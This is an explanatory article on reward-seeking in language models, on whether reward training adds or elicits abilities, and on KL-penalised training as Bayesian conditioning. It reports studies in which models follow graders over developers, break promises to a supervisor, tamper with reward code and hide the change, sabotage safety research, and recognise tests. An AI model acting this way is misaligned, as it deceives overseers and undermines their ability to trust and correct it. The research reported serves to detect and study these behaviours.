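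Turner is right that selection alone doesn't produce reward optimisers. The reply about rubbish and bins is less convincing for real training, because it holds only when the reward matches the task, and often it doesn't. Each faulty test slightly favours a model that attends to the grader. It would take experiments to measure how much difference this makes.

### The test with opposite beliefs

OpenAI and Apollo Research published such an experiment in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition is broader than Turner's, since it includes a model that pleases the grader only to serve some other aim. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests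 out of habit without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeker can behave well when good behaviour is rewarded.

Models sometimes write this reasoning down. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes an example from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from partway through training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. A model can also act on a belief without writing it down, so the team changed models' beliefs and measured whether their behaviour changed to match.

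The researchers began with harmless matters of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and both work. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership wants loops. They used a language model to write about 4,600 documents about each party's preference, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They then trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on either preference, because the copies might then have imitated that behavior.

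Both copies then did the same programming tasks. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other authority, $f$ the use of comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of loops. The gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. If 90 percent of the first copy's solutions use them and 30 percent of the second's do, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

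The documents describe a second authority because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. The two authorities now directly conflict, so the model can't satisfy both.

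To average results over different tasks, the team measured the gap in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of solutions with comprehensions from the first and second copies. This prevents a rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent from hiding an effect. A rise from 98 to 99 percent counts about as much as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds.

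The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have taken much less work. But a model may disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

### What the test found

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when those three were set against one another, so the training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on two of the other evaluations.

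The team then used the same method to study honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other swapped the two demands. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

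The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it received any documents. So the belief that finishing was rewarded changed its behavior little, and the large change came from the belief that honesty was rewarded. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

To check the method on models with known dispositions, the researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, with one version learning to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, so the team attributes this result to weak training.

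A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack programming tasks by editing the unit tests. The documents didn't mention those hacks, but both models became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences about Python code.

| Change in training | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 run, early to late checkpoint, broken promises | 16 | 78 |
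| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack, comprehensions | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack, comprehensions | 2 | 15 |

Redwood had separately judged that the gpt-oss model absorbed its training more strongly than the Kimi model, which fits the difference in the table.

The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Most of the tasks were short. The documents may have affected more than the intended beliefs, and models didn't always recall them while working. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't instill the intended beliefs. But these problems can't easily explain why the same procedure gave a much larger gap late in training than early on.

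The internal activations of other models also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

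### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether reward hacking teaches a model more than the particular hack. If it didn't, developers could fix each hack as they found it. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing users' political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own reward code, without ever training it to change that code.

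The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model that had not been through the series never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a private place to plan. In a later essay, Turner treats the low rate as support for the 2022 argument, since the model had an easy way to raise its reward and almost never used it.

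In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported much broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the team first trained a model on factual text about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning in environments the model could exploit. The model reliably learned to exploit them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

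Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain this very well, because a model that cared only about its score would have no obvious reason to sabotage research. Jagadeesh and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Rewarding it for cheating makes it more like a character who cheats, and such characters also do other bad things. If so, the effect of rewarding an act depends partly on what the act means to the model. Consistent with this, MacDiarmid's team reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour by changing what the training prompts said about hacking.

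The design shows what can happen once a model hacks, but it gives little evidence of how often normal training leads to hacking, because the team had taught the model about hacks beforehand and chosen environments where the hacks worked. The spread can also be uneven. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model made by Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacks in programming but behaved well in conversation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four games with built-in loopholes and found that the exploits carried over to other settings "in structured but limited ways". Other models could learn the exploits through supervised fine-tuning on a hacking model's output, but in several cases the exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

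### Rewarding good conduct

The persona explanation implies that rewarding good behaviour in a few settings should improve it in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure and wrote criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model got the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

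The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, the team added only conversations about health and measured behaviour on other subjects. On impossible programming tasks, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 14 to 40 percent.

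Another run shows that the reward made the difference. The team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, and found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations.

The trained model refused more often, which might explain some of the improvement. Its refusal rate rose from 13 to 24 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. When the team compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

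The new behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's score by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model also held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful advice. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

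This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can spread desirable as well as undesirable behaviour. Someone still has to specify the reward, by choosing the traits and writing the criteria. The model could also have done well on all these evaluations either because it had become more honest or because it had learned that graders reward honesty. The team checked 16 evaluations that used data from real users and found improvements on 14, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. This makes it less likely that the model was only responding to artificial-looking tests, but the researchers acknowledge that it could still have been aware of being evaluated.

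### Telling good conduct from conduct aimed at the grader

A developer has to find situations where the possible motives lead to different actions. The table combines the predictions of Højmark and colleagues with those of Mallen and Shlegeris.

| Situation, as the model believes it to be | Model that does what developers intend | Model that seeks reward | Model with a hidden long-term aim |
|---|---|---|---|
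| Grader and developers want the same thing | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Grader rewards what developers oppose | Follows developers | Follows the grader | Does whatever preserves its influence |
| Nobody is grading | Behaves the same | Hard to predict | May pursue its own aim |
| Developers openly offer high reward for a harmful act | Declines | Accepts | May decline, to avoid exposure |

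Most evaluations put the model in the first situation, where all three behave alike. The contrastive test creates the second situation, where a well-behaved model's gap would stay at zero or favour the developers, including on honesty. The fourth situation can expose a reward-seeker that isn't hiding anything, but a refusal there doesn't prove that a model has good intentions.

Models can spoil any of these tests by recognising that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's and users' preferences in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users wanted. Implanting beliefs through documents is meant to avoid this, but the team is unsure whether it will keep working if more capable models notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

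A reward-seeker can be hard to correct even after developers find it. If they penalise it for following the grader in one situation, it may learn only that the grader rewards something else in that situation. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, while developers can still change the rewards that encourage it.

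## Whether reward training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A developer worried about reward hacking or reward-seeking could use less reward training if the model would be just as capable without it, which depends on where the model's abilities come from. If the base model can already solve a problem but seldom does, a better prompt or a different sampling method might be enough. If reward training creates the ability, a developer who skips that training has to give up the ability or find another source for it, such as examples from a stronger model.

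### How little it takes to follow instructions

Researchers first found large untapped abilities in following instructions, a simpler task than problem-solving. A base model given a request may respond with more requests. LIMA, a 2023 project, corrected this with only 1,000 examples of requests and good answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) then trained models on the answers alone. The models still followed instructions, even though this training could not teach them which answer belongs to which request.

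In comparisons judged by another language model, these models beat conventionally trained ones more than 40 percent of the time, according to an online summary of the paper. Base models with no further training won less than 10 percent. Training on a single narrow task often worked too, though less well. A model trained only on school maths problems usually answered a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe.

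The team called this implicit instruction tuning. They also achieved it without training, by adjusting a base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules: end the answer sooner, avoid a few tokens and don't repeat words. The adjusted model won about 24 percent of its comparisons. Their explanation is that a base model already assigns a higher probability to a good answer to the request than to a good answer to some other request, but assigns an even higher probability to other kinds of text.

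None of this required a reward, but the models only had to produce a kind of text they had seen many times, which is much easier than solving a hard maths problem.

### Measuring ability over many attempts

For harder tasks, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

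$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts will probably look incapable of solving it if tested once. Over 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. If reward training then raises its success rate to 60 percent, the model will score much higher on single attempts, even though it could already solve the problem.

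A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Measuring pass@k also requires a grader that can recognise the successful attempts.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions of them. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tests on programming and on problems with pictures mostly started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

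The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

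To rule out guessing, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. The base model solved 25 of these on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, since a program has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts $k$. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues' first conclusion. Of 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after reward training, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

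### Evidence of new abilities

The 2025 project ProRL trained a model by reward for much longer and reported that the model could solve some problems its base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. Such a claim is hard to test on an ordinary language model because nobody knows everything the model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, therefore trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar.

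In this grammar, certain strings of letters contract to a single letter. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one contraction at a time would have taken more than 256 tokens, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, a model can turn *bae* straight into *a* without writing *bc* first. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

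On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After training with a reward for the final answer, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 circuits each, the reward-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. Before this training, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

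The token limit made these problems hard, so the original models might have reached the answers without shortcuts if they had been allowed more tokens. But the shortcuts seem to be new. The circuit model even correctly applied one that its training had never required. Reward training also depended on suitable pretraining data. The small model never reliably learned shortcuts when that data contained few chains of successive contractions.

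The team also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning but levelled off sooner. Imitation copies every step in a successful attempt, including invalid ones, while reinforcement learning also discourages steps more common in failures.

Other experiments suggest that reward training is better at teaching models to combine skills than to invent new ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write simulations of moving objects. Their success rate on unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent, but it stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. In the maths tests of *OMEGA* (2025), models improved only a little even at combining skills, and their accuracy on problems that needed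 a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

### Re-testing the crossover

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, checked whether the base models' lead at large $k$ was statistically sound. Yang required clear evidence that the reward-trained model was ahead at some small $k$ and behind at some larger one, on the same problems. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at ordinary limits on answer length. Only one met this standard, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for the number of tests.

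The length limit alone could create or hide a crossover. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit before finishing 30.6 percent of its answers, compared with 12.2 percent for its reward-trained version, which made the base model look weaker than it was. On the same 1,000 problems, this pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The figures are the reward-trained model's lead in percentage points.

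| Reward-trained model | Parameters | Lead on 1 attempt | Lead on 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the two smaller models clearly fell behind. But the larger models' leads almost disappeared, so their results show little sign of new abilities.

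These averages combine large gains on some problems with large losses on others. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reward training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang traced the whole late deficit to the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which a model had settled on one wrong answer. On other problems that the base model had rarely solved, reward training usually raised the success rate severalfold.

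Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the loss of diversity on the choice of training problems. Developers often sample eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the model's estimated success rate is 1 in 8. At that rate, pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already nearly 100 percent. Further training on that problem can't add to what the model can solve, but it can make the answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through one training set, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

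During the same training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This training could only make those wrong answers less likely, yet it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but the gain was substantial only on AIME 2025, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems.

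The effect of reward training also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model from partway through pretraining. When the same model had supervised fine-tuning first, reward training raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some losses. It models training as moving probability between strategies that many problems share. When different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises the average single-attempt score must lower success on at least one problem. The result applies to an idealised form of training, but it is consistent with the mix of gains and losses that Yang and Chen found.

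These studies weaken the claim that reward training can only bring out existing abilities, but they also suggest that doing so accounts for most of the improvement on short maths problems.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reward training mostly makes good answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling:

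$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This sharpens the distribution over complete answers, whereas the usual practice of sampling at a low temperature sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent of the time. A has six equally likely endings, so each complete answer starting with A has probability 0.1. B has only one ending, so its complete answer has probability 0.4. Sharpening the first token alone favours A, by $0.6^4$ to $0.4^4$, or 84 percent to 16. Sharpening complete answers favours B, by $0.4^4$ to $6 \times 0.1^4$, or 98 percent to 2.

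Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sampler starts with a draft, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. This is slow, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reached comparable accuracy with a method 7 to 40 times faster. Karan and Du reported results comparable to those of reward training, and sometimes better, without any training or outside grader.

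Power sampling uses the base model's own probability as the score instead of a grader's, and that probability is a proxy for correctness. If B in the example were a common mistake and A's six endings were six ways of writing the right answer, power sampling would cut the success rate from 60 percent to about 2 percent.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found smaller benefits from power sampling than Karan and Du had. On MATH-500, a benchmark of moderate difficulty, it raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the reward-trained versions of those models still scored about 10 points higher. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. It also increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12 to 22 percent, so a limit of about 8,000 tokens may have lowered its scores.

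They then looked for what else would close the gap, using 120 AIME problems and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reward-trained model's at only about 4 percent of positions.

| What the researchers changed in the base model | Solved on one attempt | Share of the reward-training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
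| Same start, and the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| The reward-trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Full reward-trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single opening word, one the reward-trained model habitually used, recovered a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from choices that the team could get only from the reward-trained model, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce that part of the gain. Hewitt's summary compares this to chess, where a strong program may agree with a weak one on 95 percent of moves, but it can still be hard to know which moves to change.

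### Searching for a better prompt

A prompt can also bring out an ability without changing the model. *GEPA* (2025) describes an automatic search in which a language model comments in writing on earlier attempts and uses those comments to improve the prompt. Across six tasks, this search outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm by 6 percent on average, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. One reason is that a written comment on a failed attempt contains much more information than a single score.

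Prompt search still requires someone to supply a measure of success for comparing prompts. If that measure is flawed, choosing the highest-scoring of many prompts can exploit the flaw, much as best-of-n sampling does. Prompt search is safer in one way, because a person can read the winning prompt and delete an instruction that only helps to pass the tests, whereas reward training spreads the same lesson across billions of parameters.

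### Short problems and long tasks

The evidence that reward training brings out abilities a model already has is strongest on short problems whose answers a computer can check. On these problems, a developer may be able to replace some reward training by sampling many answers and using a checker to pick out a correct one, though this takes more computing for every answer. The checker must still grade answers correctly.

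Training on tasks that take many steps in an environment gives more support to the view that reward training adds abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching through documents. On one set of biomedical questions, the best of two attempts after training scored higher than the best of 16 before it. On another benchmark, 37 percent of the questions that the original model had failed 16 times became at least partly solvable after training, even though those questions were left out of the training data. However, 16 attempts is a weak test of whether the original model could solve a question, because a model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 72 percent of the time.

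Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave each model 64 attempts at each question. Some questions required two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The reward-trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions, the original model 77, and a model trained to imitate expert searches 73. The reward-trained model solved five questions that the original did not and failed one that the original solved, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Reward training made no difference on maths, which was not part of the training. The team also concluded that the training had mainly changed how often the model used its existing strategies.

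In long tasks, though, changing those frequencies can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000, while one with 98 percent accuracy per step finishes 13 percent of them. The first agent has every skill it needs, but no practical amount of sampling would make it useful. Giving up reward training is therefore likely to reduce performance most on long tasks.

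## How conditioning and reward maximisation are related mathematically

Sampling many answers from a base model and keeping those that score well is a form of conditioning. The best policy that reward training with a KL penalty can reach is also exactly the base model conditioned on the score in a particular way.

Suppose a base model answers a question with a sound answer with probability 0.50, a poor answer with probability 0.49 and a trick answer with probability 0.01. The grader scores the sound answer 0.8 and the poor one 0.2. The trick answer is worthless, but it fools the grader into giving it 1.0. A policy that only maximises the score will always give the trick answer.

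### The best policy under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the formula for the best policy under the usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the base model, $p$ is any policy, $r(x)$ is the score of answer $x$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty ($\tau$ in the earlier formulas). The KL divergence is the average of $\log p(x)/\pi(x)$ over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one average:

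$$J(p) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing each denominator by $Z$, their sum over all answers, gives the distribution that the report on direct preference optimisation started from:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the previous line leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

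The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. The proof also works when $x$ is everything an agent does in a run, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it this way.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the sound answer gets a weight of $0.50 \times e^{8}$, or about 1,490. The poor answer gets $0.49 \times e^{2}$, or 3.6, and the trick answer gets $0.01 \times e^{10}$, or 220. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 87 percent for the sound answer, 0.2 percent for the poor answer and 13 percent for the trick answer.

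### Why the result is a Bayesian update

In the formula for $\pi^*$, the base model is the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood, which in Bayes' rule is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true.

Korbak and colleagues make this literal by imagining a yes-or-no event that is more likely for answers with higher scores. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so they require scores of zero or less. Subtracting 1 from every score in the example meets this requirement without changing $\pi^*$, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the likelihood is 1 for the trick answer, $e^{-2}$ (about 0.135) for the sound one, and $e^{-8}$ (about 0.0003) for the poor one.

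A developer could therefore produce the same distribution without training. Out of 10,000 answers from the base model, about 100 will be tricks, 5,000 sound and 4,900 poor. Keeping each answer with a probability equal to its likelihood leaves 100 tricks, 677 sound answers and one or two poor ones, so tricks again make up 13 percent.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers have two jobs, choosing a target distribution and finding a way to sample from it. Reward training and filtering are two ways to do the second. If the score is flawed, the target is too, and better sampling only reproduces the flawed target more accurately.

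### How the pressure changes the outcome

| Method | Sound | Poor | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 64% | 34% | 1.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87% | 0.2% | 13% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.2% | Almost 0 | Over 99% |
| Reward with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Conditioning on a score of at least 0.8 | 98% | 0 | 2% |
| Conditioning on a score of 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

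As $\beta$ falls, the sound answer becomes more common until it peaks at about 91 percent when $\beta$ is 0.16. It then declines, becoming less common than the trick answer at a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and eventually almost disappears. A developer would need to know how rare the trick is and how much the grader overrates it to calculate these values of $\beta$.

Conditioning fails in the same way when the threshold is too high. At a threshold of 0.8, the trick makes up 2 percent of the remaining outputs, but at 0.9 it would make up all of them. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are independent and have a heavy enough tail, average true quality falls back to that of the base model as the threshold rises without limit.

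In every row, the grader scores the trick answer higher. The base model protects the user because it rarely gives that answer, but only while the developer limits how far the score can override it. Switching from reward training to conditioning doesn't change this, and the score is still a proxy.

A pass mark can limit the optimisation pressure even when $\beta$ is very small. Suppose the reward is 1 for any answer that scores at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The sound and trick answers earn the same reward, so they keep their original odds of 50 to 1 at every positive $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the poor answer's probability approaches zero and the best policy approaches the base model conditioned on passing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this convergence for any pass/fail reward.

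### When the penalty is zero or training falls short

When $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer depends on the base model. With pass/fail rewards, a policy that repeats one correct proof scores as well as a policy that writes many different ones. Korbak and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "distribution collapse". It can happen even with a perfect grader, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking.

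The online version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives an example from earlier research. A language model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. One mention was enough for the full reward, but the model ended up producing repetitive text that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

A small positive $\beta$ avoids this in theory, but a real network usually can't match the target distribution exactly, and training may produce a quite different one. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. Another is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. The varied policy is much closer to the conditioned base model, but the repetitive one scores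 higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06.

This happens because the objective measures KL divergence in a direction that penalises a policy for giving answers the base model would rarely give, but not directly for dropping answers the base model often gives. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts without a large penalty, as long as the base model sometimes took them too.

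Measuring the divergence in the other direction would penalise dropped answers, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that this requires samples from the target distribution, which are hard to get. Some methods approximate this divergence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats KL-penalised reward training as a special case of matching a target distribution, and the 2022 paper argues that this matching is why the training works. The evidence is that reward maximisation alone degrades the text, while matching methods that aren't reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-penalised training.

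*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian interpretation becomes accurate only as training converges, so it doesn't exactly describe training that stops early. Dymetman points out that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty. The theorem doesn't apply to those models, though their training algorithms may still limit the size of each step.

Some people disagree that developers should try to stay near the base model. In the discussion below the online version, one commenter calls it "more of a hack", arguing that the best action usually isn't random and that a developer who wants variety should reward it. Another replies that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. The first commenter would be right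 if the grader could be trusted completely, but the example supports the reply whenever the grader might be wrong, because the trick answer's low prior probability is the only sign of a problem.

### Which conditions a prompt can express

A person can read exactly what condition a prompt imposes. But a prompt only fixes particular words, so it can't guarantee that a text contains no violence or includes a valid game of chess. It also can't select the sound answer in the example if the trick answer can begin with the same words.

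A prompt can still change the prior. Suppose a prompt that introduces the answer as the work of a careful expert lowers the trick's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 and raises the poor answer's probability by the same amount. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ would then give the trick a probability of about 1.5 percent instead of 13 percent.

Fine-tuning can impose any condition that a prompt can. If a text earns an extra reward of $\lambda$ for having the required word in the required place, texts without that word there become less likely by a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$ relative to texts that have it, and a large enough $\lambda$ practically eliminates them. With a suitable reward, fine-tuning can in principle impose any other condition too, provided the base model gives some probability to texts that meet it, because no reward can raise a probability of zero.

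In practice, training works only if the model sometimes produces texts that meet the condition. For example, the condition might be that a text begins with the prime factors of a very large number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but a base model would almost never write them by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning works best for properties that are easy to recognise and not too rare to begin with.

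It is also harder to tell what condition a reward has imposed. If people reward cheerful text, the model may come to write as though people were kinder than they are in its training data, or as though it were illegal to record gloomy remarks. Either would raise the score during training, but the two could lead to very different text about, for example, whether strangers help each other.

### The case for conditioning on a score

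Developers can train a model on texts labelled with their scores, then include a high score in the prompt. Supporters of this approach argue that the model will approximate the full range of texts that earned such a score, while reward training tends to narrow the range. A wider range is useful to someone who wants several different drafts to choose from.

They also point out that a developer can ask for a high score that people regularly achieve. Policies that reach such a score should exploit the raters less than the policy with the highest possible score. In the example, asking for exactly 0.8 would exclude the trick answer, but only because no trick happens to score 0.8.

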